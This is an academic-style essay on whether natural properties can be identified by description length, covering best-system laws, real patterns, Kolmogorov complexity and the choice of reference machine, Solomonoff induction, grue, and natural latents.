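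Her example is hunger. Suppose that in humans hunger consists in the firing of certain neurons, and in Martians in the firing of different cells, "meurons". At some stage the laws include two for each species. One connects the firing rate with how low the creature's energy stores were just before, and the other with how much the creature wants to eat just after. At the next stage we can define being hungry as having some property that figures in laws of those two forms. The definition mentions no species and stays the same length however many there are. We can then add "Hungry predators take higher risks while hunting" to the laws with little extra complexity, and hunger is natural because it figures in that law. The connection between hunger and energy stores does not become a law about hunger, because it already follows from the definition. To count as natural, a property has to figure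 in generalisations beyond those that define it.

Similarly, a thing is green if it has some property that figures in a law about reflecting light in a certain way. The shortest definition of grue arguably contains the definitions of green and blue, so a system that uses "grue" needs longer definitions to convey the same information. The account also improves on Lewis's treatment of truncated pain. A shorter definition is no longer enough, because the property must also be worth including in an axiom, and generalisations about pain in every creature except octopuses are presumably no better than generalisations about pain.

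### Chavens and reck

Schwarz calls this a nice idea but doubts that it works, first because the hierarchy may never get past its first stage. He argues that if the best system at stage 1 uses only predicates for fundamental properties, then definitions add as much complexity at stage 2 as at stage 1, and the same system comes out best at every later stage. There would then be no laws of genetics, and nothing above physics would be natural. The best system at stage 1 may contain some higher-level predicates, but that is an open empirical question, whereas nobody doubts that the higher-level sciences have laws.

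The objection needs more argument, because stage 2 always adds a predicate that Schwarz's summary leaves out, "is a level-1 law". With it we can define properties by their role in the level-1 laws. But if those laws mention only properties like mass and charge, then only those properties have a role in them, and it is hard to see how we could use them to define neurons. A defender could answer that standards that admit enough laws to fill a library will also admit some chemistry at stage 1, since hydrogen may have a fairly short physical definition. That seems possible, but nobody has worked it out.

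His second objection is that the hierarchy would count some gerrymandered properties as natural. Suppose that "all ravens are black" and "all cherries are red" are both laws at some stage. Call a thing a *chaven* if it is a cherry or a raven, and *reck* if it is a red cherry or a black raven. "All chavens are reck" implies both original laws, so at the next stage one axiom can replace two. Being a chaven and being reck would then count as natural properties.

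Whether the replacement pays depends on the exchange rate between axioms and definitions. Suppose we count "every", "if–then", "and" and "or" as one symbol each. The two original laws take two symbols apiece. The merged law takes two, and the definitions of "chaven" and "reck" take one and three. Let *w* be the cost of a symbol in a definition, relative to a symbol in an axiom. Merging saves length if

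2 + 4*w* < 4

and so only if *w* is below one half. At full price the merged system costs six against four, and chavens stay out. Gómez Sánchez could therefore insist on a high price for definitions. But a high price also counts against hunger, whose definition is much longer than that of "reck", and which gets in only if the generalisations about it are informative enough to make up for this.

Schwarz foresees such fine-tuning and is fairly sure that no setting will work in every case. For example, statistical regularities can become much easier to state if we reclassify a few outliers, and equations that relate three quantities can become simpler if we replace two of them with their product. The second example is less clearly a problem, because physicists don't regard momentum as gerrymandered even though it is the product of mass and velocity. But both momentum and "reck" can shorten a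 statement of the laws, so something other than brevity has to distinguish them.

### Patterns in data

Another tradition starts from data instead of a list of fundamental properties. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett proposed that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no such description. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short one, "print '01' half a million times".

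In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez state the idea in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a dataset D, written *K*(D), is the length of the shortest program that outputs D. *K*(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given another string of symbols, P, as input. If *K*(D|P) is smaller than *K*(D), then P carries information about D.

Knowing that data are compressible doesn't tell us which patterns they contain. Information theorists can divide the shortest description of a blurry picture of a cross into one part that describes the cross and another that records the noise. But the first part captures all the regularities in the data together, and scientists usually want to pick out individual ones, such as the stretches of DNA in which a certain pair of letters is unusually common. Trying to identify natural properties from a good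 compression would raise the same problem, because the compression is a single program with no list of its predicates.

James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to supply such a list by counting a pattern as real only if a full reconstruction of the data requires it. Suñé and Martínez show that this definition fails to do so. Suppose a dataset consists of three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each, joined end to end and then repeated once, for 1,200 megabytes in all. The shortest program for the dataset stores each string once and prints the sequence twice, so it takes a little over 600 megabytes. A₁ is a genuine pattern in these data. Now let Q be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise. Q carries as much information about the data as A₁ does, and no string shorter than Q can reproduce all the data. Q therefore passes Ladyman and Ross's test, as Suñé and Martínez reconstruct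 it, even though half of Q is noise.

Their replacement compares patterns with each other. Q is dispensable if some other pattern P satisfies two conditions:

*K*(D|P, Q) = *K*(D|P) and *K*(P) < *K*(Q)

The first condition means that Q adds nothing to what P provides about the data, and the second means that P is simpler than Q. A₁ satisfies both, so Q is not a real pattern.

The new definition rules out padding but not lumping. Suppose we join A₁ and A₃ into one string. No simpler string carries all of its information about the data, so it is a real pattern under the new definition even though its two halves are unrelated, which makes it the equivalent of a chaven.

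Petersen's *Composition as pattern* offers a way to avoid counting arbitrary portions of matter as objects. It proposes that some matter forms an object only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to it as a unit. We recognise a table and a lump of clay lying on it as two objects, but not a third made up of both, because describing the table doesn't help to describe the clay, so treating them together doesn't shorten the description. Half of the clay is not an object either, because the pattern that runs through it extends to the rest of the lump.

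Petersen applies these tests only to objects at a single time, but we can try them on kinds. Knowing the colour of cherries doesn't shorten a description of the colour of ravens. Cherries and ravens both consist of living cells, but so do all other organisms, so the best description would mention this once for all of them. Chavens therefore fail the tests, as they did when we counted the full length of definitions. The tests also have some strange results. For example, two similar coins make up a new object when they touch, because "the same again, over here" is shorter than a second description from scratch. Peter van Inwagen found this incredible when Petersen presented an early version of the theory to him. Still, counting definitions as part of a description's length gives us a good reason to avoid crude gerrymandering, without relying on a list of fundamental properties.

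### Laws without naturalness

Since compression can exclude some gerrymandered predicates, several philosophers have hoped it can replace naturalness in the theory of laws altogether. Wheeler (2016) argues that if we interpret simplicity as compression, we can compare systems without appealing to natural properties. In later work, Wheeler takes the laws to be the algorithms in the best possible compression of all empirical data, and defends this view against the worry that chaos and quantum mechanics make the universe incompressible.

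Schwarz agrees that compression methods in statistics are closely related to the best-system account, and he wishes philosophers knew them better. But he says a compressor needs data in some language, and he doesn't see how we could arrive at genetics without already knowing which language to describe the phenomena in. If we just use our own language, what the laws are depends partly on us.

Alessandro Torza has developed a best-system account meant to avoid favouring any language. Its guiding idea, from the real-patterns tradition, is that laws capture patterns across time, and that a pattern is real if it allows us to compress information about particular facts. Systems may use any basic predicates. Their ranking depends partly on how long it takes to translate them into the languages of their competitors, so a system gains little from a predicate like F that is short only in its own language.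 Adding a third system in a new language can therefore change how the first two rank against each other. Torza holds that the resulting laws are objective but, contrary to Lewis, that they don't track naturalness.

The colour examples show how objective compression can fail to distinguish natural properties from unnatural ones. Suppose that all emeralds are green and all sapphires are blue. Gómez Sánchez defines a "gremerald" as an emerald observed before a certain time or a sapphire not observed before it. A "grapphire" can be defined as the reverse. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before that time, or green and not. Then all gremeralds are grue and all grapphires are bleen. These two laws have the same information, form and length as the original pair. The definitions needed to translate between the vocabularies are also equally long in both directions. If these are the only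 two languages considered, a method that treats them alike has to rank them equally. Counting the full length of definitions excluded chavens, but it can't help here because the lengths are the same. Lewis and Gómez Sánchez break the tie by defining everything in fundamental terms, which a compressor doesn't have unless someone supplies them.

One might instead break it by fixing what the laws have to account for, such as the visible motions of planets and pendulums. Sider argues that this leads to a dilemma. Physical theories contain no word for "planet", so they imply nothing about planets without further principles that connect the two vocabularies. If these principles don't count toward the theory's length, we can put every observable fact into them and leave the theory almost empty. If they do count, then two worlds that contain equally many things, and whose observable facts match one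 for one, have the same laws, however different they are microscopically. Sider thinks this comes too close to treating theories as mere instruments for prediction. A machine that compresses photographs and sentences is in much the same position, since a distinction that makes no difference to them can't affect their best compression.

The choice of data also matters in another way. Suñé and Martínez point out that any random string becomes a real pattern if we create a dataset by writing it down twice. They reply that the data must be genuine, meaning that they come from actual research, but leave open exactly what this requires. Genuine data can contain the same kind of repetition. If a library holds two copies of an old telephone directory, the shortest description of its collection will store the numbers once and copy them. The sequence of numbers is then indispensable to the compression,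 but it marks no real similarity among the subscribers. Conversely, a fundamental physical property with very few instances would barely shorten a description of the world, but Lewis would still count it as perfectly natural.

Better search would not close these gaps. A compressor that always found the shortest description would still store the directory, and it would have no basis for choosing green over grue unless its language already favoured one of them. Gómez Sánchez cites a related result by Michael Titelbaum that no formal rule for revising beliefs will reach the list of natural properties from every possible starting point. The ideal reasoner in her own account avoids this problem only because it starts out knowing which properties are fundamental.

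## How description length depends on the choice of language

So far we have compared the lengths of programs without specifying their programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for a million alternating digits, because the program is tiny in any ordinary language, but it determines whether green or grue has the shorter description. The language, or the universal computer that runs it, is called the *reference machine*, and a ranking by description length may depend more on the machine than on the properties being ranked.

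### Programs, codes and priors

Let U be a machine that takes a string of bits, the program, and either outputs another string or runs forever. The Kolmogorov complexity from the previous section, with the machine made explicit, is

*K*_U(*x*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* }

where |*p*| is the number of bits in the program *p*. We can extend this to properties by letting the complexity of a property be the length of the shortest program that takes a record of any thing and answers whether the thing has the property. Lewis's criterion has the same form, with the canonical language in place of U.

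Statisticians who follow the principle of *minimum description length* apply a similar idea to hypotheses. They describe some data D in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then whatever H leaves open about D, and they choose the H that minimises the total:

*L*(H) + *L*(D|H)

Suppose a mine has yielded 1,000 emeralds, all green, and our records allow only "green" or "blue". Listing the colours takes 1,000 bits. If we instead state the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, the colours need no further bits, so the total is the length of the hypothesis, perhaps 30 bits. A hypothesis that lists the colour of each stone also leaves nothing more to record, but it takes about 1,000 bits to state, so the minimum description length principle rejects it.

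Choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing their prior probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that description lengths correspond to probability distributions, with shorter descriptions matching higher probabilities. A description of *L* bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the probability.

Ray Solomonoff used this correspondence in 1964 to define a prior, a starting assignment of probabilities, over all sequences of bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives it as

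λ_U(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*|

where the sum runs over every program *p* that makes U print something beginning with *x*, leaving out programs that merely add bits to one that already does so. If there were only three such programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, the prior of *x* would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16. This is roughly the chance that U would print a sequence beginning with *x* if we fed it the results of coin tosses. To predict whether the next bit will be 1, we divide λ_U(*x*1) by λ_U(*x*). Proponents have called the prior "objective" and "universal", but its formula contains U.

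### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Their main defence is a theorem about switching machines. A machine is *universal* if it can run the programs of any other machine V once we put a suitable interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter is the string *v*, then U(*vp*) = V(*p*) for every program *p*, and so *K*_U(*x*) can exceed *K*_V(*x*) by at most |*v*|. The same holds in the other direction if V is universal too. For any two universal machines there is therefore a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

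|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

This is the invariance theorem. The number *c* is constant in that it doesn't depend on *x*, but it may be large. Andrei Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) gives a rough estimate of ten thousand to a hundred thousand bits, based on the interpreters of early home computers, which took up several kilobytes.

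An error of a few hundred bits matters little when measuring the description length of a novel, but it can reverse a comparison between two short definitions. When we change machines, one definition may become *c* bits longer while the other becomes *c* bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2*c*. If *c* is 300, that is 600 bits. In a language with words for green and blue, the definition of grue is longer than that of green only by a date, a second colour and a few connecting words, which take far fewer than 600 bits.

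### Green and grue on two machines

Suppose machine A has basic commands for green and blue, and machine B has basic commands for grue and bleen. On both machines, a basic colour command takes 4 bits. Both also have a conditional, "if observed before *t* … otherwise …". It takes 16 bits, of which 4 encode the instruction and 12 encode *t* as one of 4,096 possible dates.

| Property | Shortest definition on A | Bits | Shortest definition on B | Bits |
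|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 4 | grue if observed before *t*, otherwise bleen | 24 |
| blue | blue | 4 | bleen if observed before *t*, otherwise grue | 24 |
| grue | green if observed before *t*, otherwise blue | 24 | grue | 4 |
| bleen | blue if observed before *t*, otherwise green | 24 | bleen | 4 |

We can make the machines universal by reserving one more opening command on each. After that command, the machine runs a program in some ordinary language. If those programs are long, the lengths in the table don't change.

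The ranking reverses completely. If the rest of the sentence "all emeralds are …" costs the same in every case, then on machine A the prior odds of green against grue are

2^−4 / 2^−24 = 2^20 = 1,048,576

or about a million to one. On machine B they are about a million to one the other way. The invariance theorem holds throughout, since no definition in the table changes by more than 20 bits.

On B, the definition of green mentions a date, so we can't reject grue because its definition mentions one. A better objection is that a device for detecting grue needs a clock, while a device for detecting green does not. This is true if the device receives a record of the wavelengths of light that a thing reflects. If it instead receives records that classify things as "grue" or "bleen", the program for green has to check the date. Neth notes that any application of Solomonoff's method depends on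 how we encode the world in bits, as well as on the machine. Physics may give us reason to record wavelength, but then we have identified the natural property through physics rather than program length.

The same reversal occurs in more familiar languages. In *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, Avni (2024) compares an endless sequence of zeros with twenty zeros followed by endless ones. In an invented language that resembles C, the shortest program for the first sequence has 19 characters and the shortest for the second has 55. If we add a single command, "twentyzeros()", that prints the second sequence, the shortest program for that sequence shrinks to 13 characters, making it the simpler of the two.

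### Why more data does not settle it

When evidence comes in, we multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Before *t*, the green and grue hypotheses make the same prediction about each new emerald, so the ratio is 1. After a million emeralds, someone using machine A still favours green by a million to one, and someone using B still favours grue by the same margin. The first emerald found after *t* will refute one of the two hypotheses. But there is always another grue-like property with a later date, and a machine on which that property is basic, so the evidence never eliminates every such rival.

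Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run. For any two universal machines, the prior based on one gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. As Neth explains, the predictions of the two priors therefore almost surely converge as the data grow. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a corresponding practice among theorists of proving only results that hold for every universal machine. One such result is that after *n* ones in a row, the probability of another one approaches 1 as *n* grows. But this result concerns only the limit, and on a sufficiently odd machine the probability is still not close to 1 after ten million ones.

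Long-run convergence helps even less with ranking properties, because it concerns predictions. Observing emeralds may settle whether they are all green, but not whether green is a more natural property than grue. If every emerald found after *t* turned out to be blue, "all emeralds are grue" would be true, but on Lewis's view green would still be the more natural property. No discovery about emeralds would change the complexity of green on a given machine either. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and study an ever longer sequence, their complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Definitions fall under the second case, because a definition is a fixed string and no further data will arrive to reduce the difference.

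The predictive success of people who use words like "green" is not enough by itself to justify choosing their language, because every prediction that "green" got right before *t*, "grue" got right as well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a learner starts with no preference among the possible sequences of problems, then even when it knows the full solutions to many past problems, every solution to the next one is equally likely. To learn from experience which languages are good, it must already favour some patterns of success over others.

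### Any ranking of a finite list

Machine B is not an isolated oddity. We can construct a universal machine that puts any finite list of properties in any order we like. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine, U′, as follows:

- the program 1 outputs the definition of grue;
- the program 01 outputs the definition of green;
- any program that begins with 00 runs the rest of the program on U.

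Grue has a complexity of 1 on U′, and green has a complexity of 2. U′ is universal because it can run everything that U can, using two extra bits. To do the same for a list of *n* properties, we give the first the program 1, the second 01, the third 001 and so on, and put *n* zeros in front of every program for U. The *i*th property on the list then has a complexity of exactly *i*. There are infinitely many such machines for each ordering, because we can start from any universal machine U.

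So if we accept only comparisons that hold on every universal machine, no property on a finite list is simpler than any other. Similarly, a universal prior in Solomonoff's sense can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff's approach but acknowledge this, and conclude that simplicity "appears to be a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

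The construction also shows why we can't exclude perverse machines for being inefficient. U′ is at most two bits worse than U on any string, and it is better on grue. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried a different criterion, that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate. He imagined universal computers emulating one another at random. If this process had a stable long-run distribution, it would give each computer a weight without anyone having to choose it. Müller proved that no such distribution exists over the set of all computers. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers might remove some of the dependence on the choice of language, but we would then need a reason for choosing that subclass.

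Averaging over machines doesn't help either, because it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a prior over machines, each of which supplies its own prior over data. If the prior over machines includes all universal machines, the resulting class of priors is the same one that Solomonoff's method yields with a single machine.

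### Neth's dilemma

All this assumes that we can find the shortest program, but no algorithm does so for every string. A shorter program that is still running might eventually print the right output, and we have no general way to tell whether it will. So we have to approximate, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time. Neth argues that the need to approximate undermines the appeal to long-run convergence.

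The argument relies on a construction that Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, the construction builds a sequence one bit at a time, always adding the bit that the prior makes less likely, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives to the first *n* bits shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The sequence is itself computable, because a computer can carry out each step. Every computable prior therefore gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and no Solomonoff prior does this.

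Two computable priors that exclude different sequences are not guaranteed to converge. In an example from Neth, one prior treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and the other assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0. If the data are all zeros, the first always gives the next zero a probability of one half, while the second gives it a probability of 1. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method, including these two, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior under some choice of universal machine and search limit.

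Proponents must therefore choose between the exact priors, which converge but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, which need not converge. They could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid. Or they could say that the approximation only shows what an ideal, uncomputable prior implies, but Neth doubts that a physical system could have such a prior.

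A trained network is a computable device, so the dilemma applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so is biased towards simplicity on that measure. So the finding that networks have a learned simplicity prior, a tendency to settle on some functions before others that fit the data equally well, is informative only if someone specifies the measure independently. Even then, we would need a reason to think that this measure, rather than one of the many alternatives, is related to naturalness.

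### Choosing the language by naturalness

The most direct remedy is to require a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. In *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, Bradley (2020) proposes, as a rule of rational belief, that we describe each hypothesis using only predicates for perfectly natural properties and give a higher prior to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

Bradley gives an example with two emeralds, *a* and *b*, and assumes for illustration that green and blue are perfectly natural. Someone observes *b* before time *t* and *a* afterwards.

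| | Prior if all four cases are equal | Prior that favours uniformity in green and blue | Prior that favours uniformity in grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| both green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| *a* blue, *b* green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *a* green, *b* blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| both blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| probability that *a* is green, once we learn that *b* is | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Seeing that *b* is green doesn't change the probability that *a* is green under equal priors, but raises it under the second prior and lowers it under the third. "Both emeralds are green" and "both emeralds are grue" have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't justify choosing the second prior over the third. Bradley's rule can, because it bars "grue" and "bleen" from the language.

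We can't use Bradley's rule to detect naturalness, because applying it requires knowing in advance which properties are more natural. To choose machine A over machine B, we must already know that green is more natural than grue. If we then compute description lengths on A and conclude that green is more natural, we are only repeating the assumption we used to choose A. The rule may still be a good account of why people ought to expect green emeralds.

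Bradley assumes that a rational agent, given the properties that occur in a possible world, can work out which of them are perfectly natural without any further evidence, but leaves open how the agent would do so. The rule also doesn't compare worlds with entirely different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one, so it can't help someone who is unsure which list of fundamental properties is correct. If physics supplies the list, we can use it to rank less fundamental properties, but that is Lewis's criterion again, with the difficulties over cats and pain discussed above.

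### Choosing it by experience

Avni thinks we can deal with grue without assuming anything about natural properties. His "Neo-Carnapian" method is named after Rudolf Carnap, who tried to exclude grue by allowing only concepts tied to a particular sense, such as sight or hearing. Avni's method needs no list of concepts. It numbers an agent's experiences, starting with 0. Each later experience gets the same number as an earlier one if the agent can't tell the two apart, and the next unused number otherwise. We then give higher priors to simpler patterns of numbers.

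An endless run of green emeralds produces only zeros, while twenty green emeralds followed by blue ones produce twenty zeros and then ones. Calling the first twenty "green" or "grue" doesn't change either sequence, because the label doesn't affect whether the experiences are alike. If the first pattern is simpler, the agent should expect more green emeralds.

The method removes one source of arbitrariness, since we no longer have to choose names for colours, but the answer now depends on the agent's senses. Avni imagines a Martian who can't see colours but hears a beep whenever it encounters something grue. After twenty beeps, the Martian should expect more beeps, and so more grue things. Avni accepts this, and it seems reasonable for the Martian. But ranking properties by the same method would put green first for us and grue first for the Martian, although the emeralds are the same. The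 ranking would measure which things a perceiver can tell apart, whereas Lewis wanted to know which things are alike.

Bradley uses jade as a more familiar example. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals with few fundamental properties in common, but both count as jade, and to most people they look and feel the same. Bradley observes that in the dispute over whether "jade" is a fit word for scientific laws, nobody seems to have defended it on the ground that all jade looks alike. If looks don't justify generalising about jade, a detector shouldn't treat the two minerals as one natural kind just because an observer or a camera can't tell them apart.

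The method is also hard to apply to real people, who hardly ever have two experiences that are exactly alike. Each person's pattern would contain a new number every time, and the simplest continuation would be more new numbers. Avni treats the method as an ideal that need not fit actual human beings. More importantly, the method still requires a measure of simplicity. On a machine with the command "twentyzeros()", the pattern that switches to ones is simpler, so the agent should expect blue emeralds. Avni recognises this, and assumes for the sake of argument that someone has solved the problem of measuring simplicity. He claims that, given a solution, his method needs fewer further assumptions than Bradley's. That may be right, but for a detector we can't assume a solution, because the dispute is about how to measure simplicity.

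### Choosing it by agreement

If no machine is privileged, perhaps everyone could agree on one, and several people have proposed candidates. Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's prior its rigorous form, constructed one. Gregory Chaitin based another on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp found a universal program in combinatory logic that takes only 425 bits. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's. Tromp's is attractive because it is small, but the 425 bits are measured in its own notation, so choosing the smallest machine requires first choosing a notation.

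Levin pointed out that even a difference of a hundred bits can be unacceptable, because complexity often appears as an exponent. It does in the prior odds of green and grue, for example. He hoped to reduce the arbitrariness to tens of bits. Ideally it would be only a few, but he wrote that this would require "a very explicit idea of the concept of 'naturalness'". He meant the naturalness of complexity measures, not of properties, but a detector based on description length would need a natural complexity measure to find natural properties.

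Agreeing on a reference machine would make simplicity rankings reproducible across laboratories, but it wouldn't give us any evidence about whether green or grue is more natural. Different machines can rank the two differently, so the convention would only settle which one we call simpler. A convention is enough for units of temperature because Celsius and Fahrenheit put objects in the same order from cold to hot.

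Ebtekar and colleagues offer a less arbitrary standard. They measure how accessible information is to a particular learner, rather than seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. Their reference machine is a universal computer with access to everything the learner already has. Someone with no relevant resources has to copy out the whole play to specify *Hamlet*. Someone with the right software can use a compressed file, someone with a suitable Internet connection can use a one-line command, and someone who knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They prove that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff's method, applied with this reference machine, only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains additional information about the data.

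This is a sensible standard for prediction, because a learner should use what it knows. But as a measure of naturalness, it ranks being a cappuccino as more natural than being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules, because English speakers have a shorter way to refer to the drink. That ranking would change if people stopped drinking coffee and forgot the word, but Lewis's ranking would not.

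## When learners with different languages must share a concept

The choice of language would matter less if learners with different languages had to end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that they often will. As Wentworth describes this *natural abstraction hypothesis*, abstraction usually means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. These summaries tend to be short compared with a full description of that part. A litre of air contains over 10²² molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume give nearly all the information that helps predict its condition a minute later. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that learners of very different designs converge on approximately the same ones.

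The prediction that learners converge is separate from Wentworth's account of which concepts they converge on. Learners might converge on concepts that the account doesn't describe, and the account might be good mathematics even if trained models shared few concepts. How much trained models share has to be measured, and a later section discusses this.

One reason to expect some convergence is that people can communicate through language. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Many different classes contain those same examples, so the baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Lewis used eligibility in a similar way, to narrow down what a word could mean. The mathematics in *Natural Latents* is meant to explain how two learners could narrow down the candidates in the same way without coordinating.

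### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. To explain how the parts are related, each uses a *latent variable*, a quantity they don't observe directly. So far, Alice's latent variable need not resemble Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

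- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone. That is, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any chunk of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing more about those in a distant chunk.

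The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant variable. To see why, let M be a mediating variable and R a redundant one, and fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. So R has just one value for each value of M.

Suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's fully explains how the parts are related. The theorem implies that Bob's variable determines Alice's, whatever language he thinks in. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same values.

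The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. To guarantee that Bob can translate her variable, Alice must therefore choose one that can be recovered from each part alone, which makes it a natural latent.

### A coin with two possible biases

Someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. They flip the chosen coin to produce two batches of results of the same size. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. How well it satisfies redundancy depends on batch size. If most flips in one batch are heads, the best guess from that batch is the 0.7 coin, and if most are tails, it is the 0.3 coin.

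| Flips per batch | Chance of guessing the wrong coin from one batch | Uncertainty left about the bias | Information the batches share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016% | 0.00006 bits | 0.9999 bits |

Before any flips, the uncertainty about the bias is one bit. A batch of 100 flips removes almost all of it, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent. The approximate version of the theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's variable, once Bob's is known, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, this limit is about 0.0001 bits. Even if Bob has never thought about coins, any variable he uses to explain why the two batches have similar numbers of heads will reveal which coin was flipped.

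With single flips this guarantee disappears. Bob can use the result of the first flip as his variable, which mediates perfectly but leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias. He and Alice make identical predictions about both flips, yet he can't translate her concept. A constant comes closer to being a natural latent than the bias does, because anyone can recover it from either flip and it leaves only 0.02 bits of shared information unexplained. So with the same coin and a tolerance of 0.05 bits, Alice and Bob share a concept when each part has 100 flips and need no concept when each part is a single flip. With ten flips in each part, neither the bias nor a constant does well.

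### The version for description lengths

The theorem has a counterpart that uses program lengths instead of probabilities. Suppose a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings the kind of drink the customer expected. Suppose also that both learn by looking for the shortest program that outputs their data. Why did they sort the drinks the same way?

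Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be records of individual drinks. A string M satisfies mediation if M, together with a separate remainder for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the records. Any information that bears on more than one drink then has to be in M. A string R satisfies redundancy if, for every single drink, R and some remainder are close to the shortest description of that drink's record. R can then contain only information that every drink carries. It follows that a short program computes R from M:

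*K*(R | M) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log *K*(*x*))

Here ε and ε′ measure how much longer the two descriptions are than the shortest ones, *x* stands for all the records together, and O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". If the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, a short program converts either string into the other. When there are several kinds of drink, they can look for a way to group the drinks so that those in the same group share a natural latent and those in different groups share nothing. Any such grouping is unique up to the errors.

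This improves on treating the shortest program as a single block, because it separates what the drinks share from what is specific to each. But in the derivation, both learners have the same reference machine and background knowledge. Under the invariance theorem, giving them different machines adds only a constant to the errors, though that constant can be larger than the difference between green and grue. On machine A from the previous section, a program of about 20 bits turns a definition of green into a definition of grue, so the two count as the same concept under a result that ignores short conversions.

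### What still has to be chosen

The probabilistic version removes one kind of language dependence completely. Suppose Alice records emeralds as green or blue, and Bob records them as grue or bleen. If both also record dates, each can convert the other's records without loss. Independence and recoverability don't change under such a conversion, so the same variables are natural latents in both sets of records.

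For the same reason, natural latents can't show which set of records is better. Suppose all emeralds are certain to have the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or blue. Let the parts be the emeralds found before *t* and those found after it. The shared colour is a natural latent. Alice recovers it by applying the same rule to both parts. Bob needs two rules, because he has to read "grue" as green in the first part and as blue in the second. The definition allows this, since f₁ and f₂ may differ. We could insist on one rule for every part, but that would amount to choosing a language, because Alice's records would pass and Bob's would fail although they contain the same information.

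The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities, including those of things nobody has observed yet. It therefore doesn't apply to the two people in Goodman's example, one of whom expects green emeralds after *t* and the other grue ones.

Learners can also end up with different concepts when only a little evidence separates their views. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so about fifty bits of evidence would convert either to the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, whereas Bob's is empty. One commenter replied that this may be how concepts should behave, because a short report of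 a decisive experiment can make scientists replace one theory of the brain with another. That seems right, but then the concepts depend on which theory is correct, and a learner has to settle that by other means.

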